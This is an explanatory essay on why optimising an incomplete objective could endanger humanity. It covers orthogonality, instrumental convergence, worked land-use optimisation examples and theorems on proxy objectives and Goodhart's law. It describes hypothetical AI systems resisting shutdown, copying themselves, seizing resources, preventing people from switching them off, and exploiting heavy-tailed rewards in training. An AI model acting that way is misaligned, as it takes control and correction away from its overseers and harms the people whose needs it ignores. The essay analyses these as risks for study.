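# Why optimising an incomplete objective could be dangerous: instrumental convergence in the space of possible minds

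## Background: objectives, optimisers and the space of possible minds

Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence could destroy humanity without any malice, by pursuing a goal that leaves out things people need in order to live. Writers on the subject use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave an often-quoted short version of the worry in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), written for Edge.org. He considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly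 what he asked for.

Russell was joining an existing debate. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had publicly warned that AI might threaten human survival, and the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier thought the warnings did harm. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, described the fear as a religious story told in technical terms. He asked readers to imagine cheap, 3-D printed assassination drones, controlled first by terrorists and then by an AI. He argued that it hardly matters which of them is in control, because the danger lies in the actuator, the device that acts on the physical world. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) quotes a different objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, that people who fear AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, as though being intelligent meant wanting to rule.

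Russell's reply is relevant to both points. In the longer extract republished by FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he set aside consciousness and said that the concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions. The first problem he named was that the goals designers write down may not match human values, which are very hard to define. The second was that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and gain resources because both help with its task, even if it has no will to dominate. As for actuators, he said that a highly capable decision-maker with an internet connection would already have access to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. Russell wanted the field to change its own aim, rather than have governments regulate basic research. The new aim would be intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of intelligence as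 such, and he saw cause for optimism if the field adopted it.

### Objectives, variables and goals

Russell's sentence uses the vocabulary of mathematical optimisation. To illustrate most of it, suppose a courier firm uses software to plan its delivery rounds. A *variable* is anything that can differ from one plan to another, such as the number of parcels delivered, the fuel burned, the driver's minutes of rest or the noise in residential streets. The *objective* is the function the software tries to make as large as possible, such as parcels delivered minus a charge for fuel. A *constraint* is a limit on the plans the software may choose, such as a law that requires 45 minutes of rest.

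An *optimiser* is anything that searches for options that score well on an objective, and a *maximiser* is an optimiser that takes the highest-scoring option. For example, a person looking for a cheap flat is optimising loosely if they view flats until one seems cheap enough, and is a maximiser if they check every flat in town and take the cheapest.

In symbols, let the variables be $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The objective $f$ depends on only the first $k$ of them if

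$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = g(x_1, \dots, x_k), \qquad k < n.$$

For the courier firm, $n$ is 4 and $k$ is 2. Changing rest or noise alone does not change the score $f$. Russell calls such variables "unconstrained", which can mislead because the law on breaks does constrain the driver's rest, even though rest is not in the objective, so *omitted variables* is a clearer name.

An omitted variable may still have a *coupling* to the objective, meaning that raising the objective changes the variable, for example through a shared resource or a side effect. The driver's rest and deliveries use the same working hours. If more driving always means more parcels, and the extra parcels outweigh the extra fuel, the best-scoring plan gives the driver exactly the 45 minutes of rest that the law requires, and would give none without the law.

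Economists call an agent's objective its utility function. When outcomes are uncertain, a maximiser in their sense picks the action with the highest *expected* utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Russell meant this measure when he wrote of the quality of decisions.

Philosophers distinguish an agent's *final goal*, which it wants for its own sake, from an *instrumental goal*, which it wants as a means to the final one. If a woman saves up for a plane ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and the money is an instrumental one. She would no longer need the ticket if her sister moved in next door.

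### The space of possible minds

The worry concerns minds in general rather than any particular program, so the people who hold it needed a way to talk about all minds at once. Aaron Sloman, of the University of Birmingham, supplied one in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". He was challenging a habit of thought in philosophy, and the paper had little to do with dangerous machines. Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds* that Sloman wanted researchers to abandon the idea of a single major boundary between things with minds and things without. He proposed a space with many divisions and extremes that includes thermostats, bacteria, squirrels and people. Researchers would describe each kind of mind in it by what it can and cannot do.

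The space of possible minds is meant to be very large. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes the animals that evolved on Earth, any extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every AI that anyone might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates minds with software and concludes that there are infinitely many of them.

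Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk), used the same picture in 2008 to warn about prediction. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he argued that humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, while "AI" is more like a word for everything that isn't a duck, rather than a name for one natural class. Two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia, so he considered it a trick question to ask what "AIs" will do.

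The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of possible minds. Hannah Arendt, the political theorist, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem enormously different because we judge the distance on a scale fitted to human beings. If you saw their brains side by side, you might be unable to tell which was whose. Bostrom thinks even an alien would probably care about food, injury, offspring and perhaps reputation, as we do, because evolution would have shaped it too. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. Bostrom adds that such a mind would be easier to make than one with human-like values.

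### The orthogonality thesis

These examples rest on what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which does not include wisdom or good judgement about which ends are worth having.

He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal because it would not have enough memory. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

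One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is good and then want it. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom thinks the thesis survives even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Its makeup might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, he thinks a superb planner could still lack the faculty for grasping them.

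Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own future in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit called this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and the thesis concerns only planning.

The thesis is only about what is possible in principle, so we cannot infer from it what engineers are likely to build. Bostrom also notes that it does not imply anyone could easily give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choosing.

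The orthogonality thesis was meant to refute the belief that a smarter machine must also be a kinder one. Bostrom lists traits that people associate with wisdom, including benevolence, humility, scientific curiosity and indifference to possessions, and says that we cannot assume a superintelligence would have any of them. Pinker accepted the thesis, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and MIRI welcomed the agreement. But Pinker took the separation of intelligence from goals as a reason for calm, since a clever machine need not want power. MIRI replied that power could still be useful to a machine that did not value it for its own sake.

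### Instrumental convergence

That answer rests on a second thesis, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had put forward four years before Bostrom's paper. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies "present unless explicitly counteracted". In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he said, the robot will resist attempts to unplug it, break into other computers to copy itself, and try to steal resources. Its reasons all come from its goal of playing chess, since it can't play when it is switched off and would play better with better algorithms.

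Omohundro said that basic resources help with "almost all goals". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016), a later note on his site, mentions "perverse" goals to which this reasoning does not apply, such as turning oneself off, but dismisses them as irrelevant to most real systems.

Bostrom adopted Omohundro's idea that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, and his name for it, instrumental convergence, is now standard. He discusses five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered (which he calls goal-content integrity), better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. An agent with good enough technology can use resources for nearly any purpose. Bostrom was wary of Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most adults in modern societies file tax returns whatever their other goals,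 for example, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's formal wording is also more cautious than Omohundro's. He says that reaching a convergent instrumental goal raises an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue it. A wide range need not be a majority. There are infinitely many prime numbers, of every size, yet most whole numbers are not prime. But in the sentence leading up to the definition, Bostrom makes a stronger claim, about "almost any" intelligent agent and "almost any" final goal. MIRI also made the stronger claim when it wrote, in its reply to Pinker, that taking over the world is a good idea for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have.

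### The argument in six steps

Together, these ideas form a single argument. A machine that calculates digits of pi, a favourite example of both Bostrom and MIRI, can illustrate it.

1. **A capable mind maximises an objective.** It searches through the actions open to it and takes the one that scores highest. The pi machine picks whatever plan yields the most digits.
2. **The objective omits many variables.** The number of digits is the only thing that counts towards the pi machine's score. The temperature of the oceans, the food supply and the number of living people do not.
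3. **Optimisation pushes the omitted variables that are coupled to the objective to extremes.** Computers need matter and energy, so the amount of matter and energy left for everything else is coupled to the number of digits, and more digits mean less of it.
4. **Human life and human control over the future depend on some of those variables.** People need a narrow range of temperatures, land for crops, and the ability to switch a machine off.
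5. **This holds for most of the objectives a mind could have.** Replace digits of pi with paperclips or counted grains of sand, and steps 2 to 4 go through as before.
6. **So there is some reason to expect catastrophe from the minds that people actually build.** If most possible objectives lead to disaster in the hands of a capable maximiser, then an objective that nobody has chosen with great care will probably do so as well.

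Russell's sentence covers steps 2 and 3, and its remark about variables that people care about covers part of step 4. His "often" is weaker than the wording of step 3. Under the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence would not rule out the dangerous objectives, so the possibilities counted in step 5 remain open. Instrumental convergence is a reason to think that those objectives would lead to similar behaviour, but step 5 depends on the "almost any" version of it, and Bostrom's formal definition covers only "a wide range". Step 6 is a *counting argument*, an inference from what is true of most possible things of some kind to what is probably true of the one we get. It is also the first step about machines that somebody builds rather than minds that could exist.

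## Why optimising some variables pushes others to extremes

Russell's sentence mentions variables that the objective does not depend on, but it omits the coupling that step 3 requires. Without that coupling, the claim is false, as a small planning problem can show.

Suppose a company owns 100 hectares and uses a program to divide them into $a$ hectares of factory land and $b$ hectares of farmland, so that $a + b = 100$. The program also chooses the colour of the factory roof. Its objective is the factory's output, which is $\ln a$. Farmland and roof colour are both omitted variables.

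The logarithm has diminishing returns. Going from 10 hectares of factory to 11 adds about 0.095 to the score, while going from 99 to 100 adds only about 0.010. But the slope of $\ln a$ is $1/a$, which is positive however large $a$ becomes, so the best plan is $a = 100$ and $b = 0$. Sparing ten hectares of farmland would lower the score of 4.605 by only 0.105, but a maximiser still converts them, because farmland adds nothing to the score.

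The roof, by contrast, gets the same score whether it is grey, green or red, so its colour depends on some accident of the search, such as which option the program tries first. An arbitrary value can still be unsafe, since people might need a variable to stay within a narrow range. But nothing pushes the roof towards one end of the colour scale, and if repainting cost anything, the program would leave it alone.

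Farmland is also missing from the objective, but it competes with the factory for land. If we replace $a$ with $100 - b$, the score becomes $\ln(100 - b)$, which falls with every hectare of farmland, so the best plan leaves none. A side effect can also be pushed to an extreme without sharing a resource. If every hectare of factory sends ten lorries a day through the next village, the best plan sends a thousand, the most the site can produce.

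### Corners and interiors

An optimiser's *feasible set* is all the options open to it, which for the company means every way of dividing the land. The best option often lies at the edge of this set. The reason is easiest to see in a *linear programme*, where the objective and the constraints are all linear, so one more unit of anything always has the same effect. Cook (2015), in *Natural optima occur in the middle*, describes the constraints as forming a many-sided shape, like a diamond, with the best point at one of its corners.

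If you move from a point inside the shape in a direction that raises the score, the score keeps rising at the same rate, so there is no reason to stop before you reach a side. You can then move along the side in whichever direction raises the score until you reach a corner. If the score is the same all along that side, every point on it ties for best, including the corners.

Including a variable in the objective may not protect it. If a hectare of factory earns 3 and a hectare of farmland earns 2, then $a$ hectares of factory and $b$ hectares of farmland score $3a + 2b$. Converting a hectare of farmland to factory raises the score by 1, so the best plan is still $a = 100$ and $b = 0$.

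*The Allure of Optimal* (Ryan, 2025) gives an example with a far larger feasible set, the set of all probability distributions. The objective is an average, which is linear in the probabilities, so the optimum is also a corner solution, with all the probability on a single point.

To get an optimum in the *interior* of the feasible set, away from its edges, something has to make further gains stop being worthwhile. Suppose each hectare of factory costs 0.05, so that the score is

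$$\ln a - 0.05a.$$

The slope is now $1/a - 0.05$, which is positive below 20 hectares and negative above, so the best plan is $a = 20$ and $b = 80$. Farmland still isn't in the objective, and most of it remains only because factories have become expensive. If the cost fell to 0.005 a hectare, the slope would not reach zero until $a = 200$. That is more land than the company owns, so the program would again use all the land for factories.

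A cost keeps an omitted variable from going to an extreme only if it eventually outweighs the gains. A calculus textbook chapter, MOSAIC's *Optimization and constraint*, gives an example where it never does. The task is to cut squares from the corners of a square sheet of cardboard and fold up the sides to make the largest possible box. With no limit on the sheet, the best box is unlimited in size, which the textbook attributes to a missing second objective, to use little cardboard. It then values each cubic inch of box at 1 cent and charges 3 cents for each square inch of cardboard. The best box is still unlimited in size, because volume grows with the cube of the sheet's width and the charge only with the square. A well-proportioned box breaks even when the sheet is about 40 inches wide and earns more at every greater width.

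Trade-offs within the objective can also produce an interior solution. If the score is $\ln a + \ln b$, each hectare of farmland is worth more as farmland gets scarcer, and the program splits the land equally. Even if the factory has four times the weight, as in $4\ln a + \ln b$, the farm still gets 20 hectares.

But this kind of balance applies only to the variables in the objective. MOSAIC also describes a factory manager who has a fixed budget for workers and equipment. Workers and equipment are useless without each other, so the best plan includes both, but it also spends the entire budget. Similarly, if some of the company's land could be woodland, and the score is still $\ln a + \ln b$, the best plan has 50 hectares of factory, 50 of farm and no woodland.

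The company could instead impose a rule that at least 30 hectares must stay as farmland. The program would then leave exactly 30 under the original objective, $\ln a$. MOSAIC calls a constraint *active* if it changes the best option, as this one does. With the cost of 0.05, the rule would be inactive because the program would leave 80 hectares anyway. An active constraint has a *shadow price*, the amount the score would rise if someone relaxed the constraint by one unit. For the 30-hectare rule it is about 0.014, so a program that could weaken the rule would have a reason to do so.

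Engineers have a rule of thumb that seems to contradict this. According to Akin's eighth law of spacecraft design, which Cook quotes, the optimum in nature "is almost always in the middle somewhere", and we should distrust claims that it is at an extreme. Cook suggests that the world is often close to linear over some useful range but becomes nonlinear near the edges, which moves the optimum away from them. An optimum at the boundary may therefore be a sign that the model is unrealistic. One of Cook's readers suspected a selection effect, since problems with an answer at the boundary are often too boring to be thought of as optimisation problems.

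Akin's law is a good reason to doubt that a real company would build on all 100 hectares. A factory needs roads and workers, and the workers need food. If a hectare of crops feeds the workers for nine hectares of factory, and there is no other food, the best plan is $a = 90$ and $b = 10$. But the corrections Cook has in mind are costs to the thing being optimised. The company would keep only as much farmland as the factory can use, which might be less than the neighbours need, and it would build on the last ten hectares too if robots replaced the workers.

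### What more capability adds

A more capable optimiser has a larger feasible set. Suppose the objective is $\ln a$ and all 100 hectares start as farmland. If the company's machinery can convert only 30 hectares, the farm keeps 70 and the neighbours may hardly notice. With better machinery the company converts 60 hectares, and eventually all 100. The objective never changes, so a plan that looks harmless while the program is weak is poor evidence of what the program will do later.

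An interior optimum is more stable. With a cost of 0.05 a hectare, the program stops at 20 hectares whether it could convert 30 or 100. But a more capable program can also find new kinds of option. Suppose most of that cost pays for treating the factory's waste, and a cleverer program finds a way to pipe the waste untreated into a river, which cuts the cost to 0.005. The best plan now uses all 100 hectares and poisons the river. The state of the river had almost no bearing on the old plan, but under the new option, polluting it improves the program's score. The new option also removes most of the cost that had kept the program from converting the rest of the farm.

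Russell compared the problem to the genie in the lamp and to King Midas. Years earlier, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* had used a machine instead of a genie. In its example, you are in a wheelchair and your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You have an Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, away from the centre.

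Here the objective is distance, and your mother's survival is an omitted variable. In an ordinary rescue, a firefighter carries her fifty metres down the street, which improves both. But if the machine can use explosions, it can move her quickly and kill her in the process. Yudkowsky adds that a more powerful machine could get a better score with a nuclear weapon, or by flinging her out of the Solar System.

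He then tries to repair the wish. If you rule out any outcome that scatters the building over too large a volume, your mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. The machine also has an Emergency Regret Button, which makes a reset almost certain in any future where you press it. This should rule out outcomes you would hate, but a burning beam can still crush you before you reach the button, and the rule is satisfied because you never pressed it.

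Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." This is a stronger claim than the mathematics supports. In the land problem, a single extra term saved 80 hectares, and a patch like that can work when there are few couplings and the designer knows them all. The Outcome Pump is hard to patch because it can use any physically possible route that isn't too unlikely, and nobody could list all of those routes in advance. Yudkowsky's conclusion is more plausible for real systems that have more of this freedom.

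The story is about how much information an objective would have to contain to capture what people want. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky said that people were misreading it as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI. A machine could predict that you would be horrified by the explosion and choose it anyway, if your horror had no effect on its score.

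Yudkowsky also gives a real example from biology. Some early biologists thought that selection for small groups would lead animals to restrain their own breeding. When researchers imposed that kind of selection in the laboratory, the animals instead ate the young, especially immature females. Cannibalism keeps a group small and leaves more descendants than voluntary restraint does. He thinks the biologists missed this because they considered only solutions they would have used themselves.

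*Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, generalises the point by arguing that people look for plans that are both normal and good, so they may never consider the strange plan that scores highest. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky hypothesises that for "many classes of problems" the best solution will tend to be a "weird extreme" from our perspective, a claim about as strong as Russell's "often".

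### Uncertainty and caution

The land problem assumes that the program knows the effect of every plan. A forum post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, quotes Russell's sentence and argues that extremes are likely only when the optimiser knows its environment perfectly. Its example is a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and could already use the whole solar system to make them. The machine might still wait, because undiscovered physics might make its plan a terrible one, or a distant rival might notice the power it was using and destroy it. It would therefore avoid irreversible changes, concentrate on learning, and make paperclips only from resources it was sure it could spare. In a reply to a critic, the post's author adds that textbook optimisation lets you set a variable to any value, whatever its earlier values, but some changes in the real world can't be undone, such as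 losing the Earth to a black hole.

Irreversibility gives the company a reason to build on less farmland. If it can't turn factory land back into fields, and doesn't yet know whether it will have to feed its own workers, it should keep some farmland until it finds out. But it keeps the land only to protect factory production, and this reason for waiting disappears once it knows whether it will have to feed them.

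Learning may not be harmless either. One commenter thought that a machine looking for distant dangers would try to take a large share of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope, and to prevent people from switching it off in the meantime. Another complained that the author had not considered whether the search for information would itself lead to extremes. The author accepts that caution probably doesn't make our survival any more likely, since a machine could store our DNA as a hedge and then get rid of us. The objection therefore gives us more reason to expect a delay than moderation.

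### When Russell's "often" is true

For any omitted variable $b$, let $V(b)$ be the best score the optimiser can get while $b$ is held at a given value. A maximiser is certain to set $b$ to an extreme exactly when $V$ is highest at an end of the range that $b$ can take, and nowhere in between. For roof colour $V$ is flat, so any colour will do. For farmland under the original objective,

$$V(b) = \ln(100 - b),$$

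which is highest at $b = 0$. When factory land costs 0.05 a hectare,

$$V(b) = \ln(100 - b) - 0.05(100 - b),$$

which peaks at $b = 80$.

$b$ will therefore go to an extreme if a better score always requires less of it (or always more), and if the score, with all penalties included, keeps improving until $b$ reaches the end of its range. The second condition can fail if the objective has a cap or a target value, or if the penalties are steep enough. A later theorem on incomplete objectives is a related result for a whole class of problems.

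An extreme in this sense is only the end of the range that the optimiser can reach. When the company could convert no more than 30 hectares, the extreme was 70 hectares of farmland, which might have been plenty. The result is dangerous only if the optimiser can reach values that people can't tolerate, and if it searches well enough to find the plans that lead to them.

How often real variables meet these conditions is an empirical question. The conditions are easiest to meet for variables that depend on land, energy, materials or time, because almost every large project uses these and could usually use more. Russell's "often" is reasonable for omitted variables of that kind, provided the objective has no cap and no penalty that eventually offsets the gains. It is much less convincing for variables linked to the objective only through a local side effect, where a modest penalty may stop the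 optimiser well before the variable reaches an extreme.

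## What has been proved about objectives that leave things out

In the land problem, the company's program scores only the factory's output, $\ln a$. To tell whether this does any harm, we suppose that what people want is measured by $\ln a + \ln b$, which treats factory land and farmland alike. The program's score is a *proxy objective* because it stands in for what people want without matching it. The table shows what happens as the factory grows from 20 hectares.

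| Factory (hectares) | Farmland (hectares) | Proxy score, $\ln a$ | True value, $\ln a + \ln b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3.00 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |

Optimising the proxy helps people until factory and farm are equal in size, then hurts them. At 80 hectares of factory, they are back where they started. Between 90 and 99.99 hectares, the proxy score rises by about 0.1, so anyone watching only that score would think things were still improving, but the true value drops by 6.8. The true value can fall without limit, since $\ln b$ has no lower bound as $b$ approaches zero.

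### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that a class of problems behaves like this. In their model, a state of the world is a list of the $L$ attributes that people value. People's utility $U$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. In the land example, $L$ is 2 and $C = a + b - 100$.

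A human gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J < L$. The proxy is continuous and increases with each attribute it covers. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, keeping it in a feasible state, until the proxy score approaches the highest value any feasible state allows (or grows without limit, if there is no upper bound). The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

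Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a proxy attribute, and get a better score. The program built on the last hectare for the same reason. They point out that the result may not be bad for people, because the floor might be comfortable.

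Theorem 2 gives the conditions for a disaster. It requires that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states where people have at least that much utility is *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.

Suppose this condition holds. Then for any incomplete proxy and any level $u$, however low, the robot will eventually bring utility down to $u$ or below if the floor on an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can optimise fully while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

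The proof of the guarantee is short. Compactness ensures that among the states with utility of at least $u$, one has the highest proxy score. The low floor ensures that this state still has some of an omitted attribute left to take. Moving a little of it to a proxy attribute raises the proxy score above that maximum, so the new state's utility must be below $u$. A robot that keeps improving its score will therefore have to bring utility below $u$. In the table, the best-scoring split with a true value of at least 4.60 is 99 hectares to 1, and the program can get a higher score only by making people worse off.

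Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler condition that is sufficient for compactness. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility people gain from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. Roughly, the condition requires that utility and resource use are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, that every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and that sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows. The last requirement is a form of diminishing returns, which most economists would expect.

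Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, and its proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and utility always ended up below its starting level.

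However, the loss in this illustration is limited, unlike the loss in the theorem. A sum of squares also grows when an attribute becomes negative, which breaks the assumption that $C$ increases with every attribute. Taken literally, the example ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two attributes at zero, for a total of 14.1 compared with a best possible total of 20.

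### How much the assumptions matter

The theorem relies heavily on $C$ increasing with every attribute, which means that cutting any one attribute frees resources that the robot can spend on any other. The model therefore assumes that cutting any omitted attribute can help the robot pursue its objective. This is realistic for farmland, but a website can't turn every loss of community well-being into advertising revenue.

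The model also assumes that people always want more of each attribute, which isn't true of warmth, for example. We could replace temperature with closeness to a comfortable temperature, but then the theorem applies only if keeping the temperature comfortable uses resources that the robot could spend on its proxy. The proxy must also always increase with each attribute it includes, so the theorem doesn't cover a program whose goal is 50 hectares of factory and no more.

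Theorem 2 also requires that the true value can fall very low. If the neighbours can always import as much food as ten hectares would grow, the true value is $\ln a + \ln(b + 10)$. Converting all the farmland then leaves a value of 6.91, which is well below the peak of 8.01 but not disastrous. If the company had started with only 5 hectares of factory, at a value of 6.26, people would even be better off after the conversion than before.

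The proxy must also give the omitted attribute no weight at all. The earlier objective $4\ln a + \ln b$ gives farmland only a quarter of its proper weight, but optimising it still leaves 20 hectares of farm, so people are no worse off than at the start. The AI agent in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) likewise values a firm's real profits as well as a proxy score from an unauthorised task. If the score is logarithmic, the agent diverts the firm's computing capacity only until the profit lost on the next unit outweighs the gain in its score. An objective with badly chosen weights can thus do much less damage than one that leaves an attribute out.

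But gaps in an objective may be hard to avoid. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives for AI with legal contracts, which are routinely incomplete because providing for everything would be impossible or too expensive. It concludes that AI researchers should plan for a permanent difference between what the machine optimises and what people want, instead of treating it as a design error.

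Finally, the theorem describes what happens in the limit, but not how long it takes to get there. A program that stopped at 50 hectares of factory would have done only good.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is now called Goodhart's law, and the land table is an example. But some measures remain good when optimised, and researchers have tried to work out which ones in several recent papers.

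They mostly use a model in which the measure is $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is an error. Suppose a firm hires people by their test scores, which are ability plus luck. Optimising harder means raising the pass mark, and the firm wants to know whether it will keep getting better employees by doing so.

The answer depends largely on how quickly extreme errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Wealth is roughly heavy-tailed, so if two strangers have a billion dollars between them, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Height is light-tailed, so two strangers whose heights add up to four metres are probably both tall.

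*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem for each kind of error, assuming that the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, raising the pass mark makes the expected true value of those who pass grow without limit. If instead the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, their expected true value falls back to the average for the whole pool, because a very high score is then almost entirely luck. In this outcome, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic, the firm merely does no better than if it hired at random.

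They also show that a common safeguard can fail. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for straying from an earlier version of itself. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the model can earn an enormous average reward while differing very little from the earlier version, by very rarely producing text with an extremely high score. This theorem holds even if the error depends on the true value.

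*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that errors in a measure can produce the same rise and fall as in the land table. When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law (a heavy-tailed distribution), stricter selection first improves the goal and then makes it sharply worse, until it is back at the average for the whole pool. The paper also derives a rough rule for how strict selection can safely be with such errors. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, the limit is selecting the top 49%. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

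The proofs of these rises and falls all assume that the error is independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues admit seems to be false in practice. It is certainly false in the land example, where the error, the proxy score minus the true value, is $-\ln b$ and so is largest where people are worst off. If you pick a split of the land at random, this error isn't heavy-tailed, yet selecting for a high proxy score still drives the true value down without limit.

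El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this can happen even with an error that looks harmless. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. Selecting for the measure then makes the goal infinitely bad. They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is, so that their measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Out of 100,000 settings, the best scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the one that the measure ranked highest scored only 986.

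In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and define several forms of the law. In the *benign* form, the measure and the goal become uncorrelated among the top-scoring options, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the *weak* form, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the *strong* form it falls to its minimum. (The 2024 paper had used "strong" for a negative correlation among the top options.) If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the result is benign even when the two are correlated. But Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. In that case, giving the error a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so light tails don't always guarantee safety.

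Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that designers can't locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful, because they don't know the error well enough. This seems right to the extent that the company could never tell from the proxy score alone that it should stop at 50 hectares. They also think that the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation. That is harder to establish, because not knowing what an error looks like doesn't by itself make the worst kind likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the more cautious view that the effect depends on the measure, the available options and the environment, and that some proxies never become harmful.

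### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a more ambitious result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain for a very capable agent to optimise it safely. They don't assume that the objective omits an attribute or that losses are unlimited.

They define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V$ somewhere between the performance of these two robots, so a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

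Their theorem says that to stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V \log_2 \frac{V}{\varepsilon} + (1 - V)\log_2 \frac{1 - V}{1 - \varepsilon}\right]$$

bits of information about what people want. Here $\varepsilon$ is roughly the value people would get from an agent with an arbitrary objective, and $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking the most attainable outcome. The bracket grows as safe outcomes get rarer. Dividing by $p$ reflects the fact that one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

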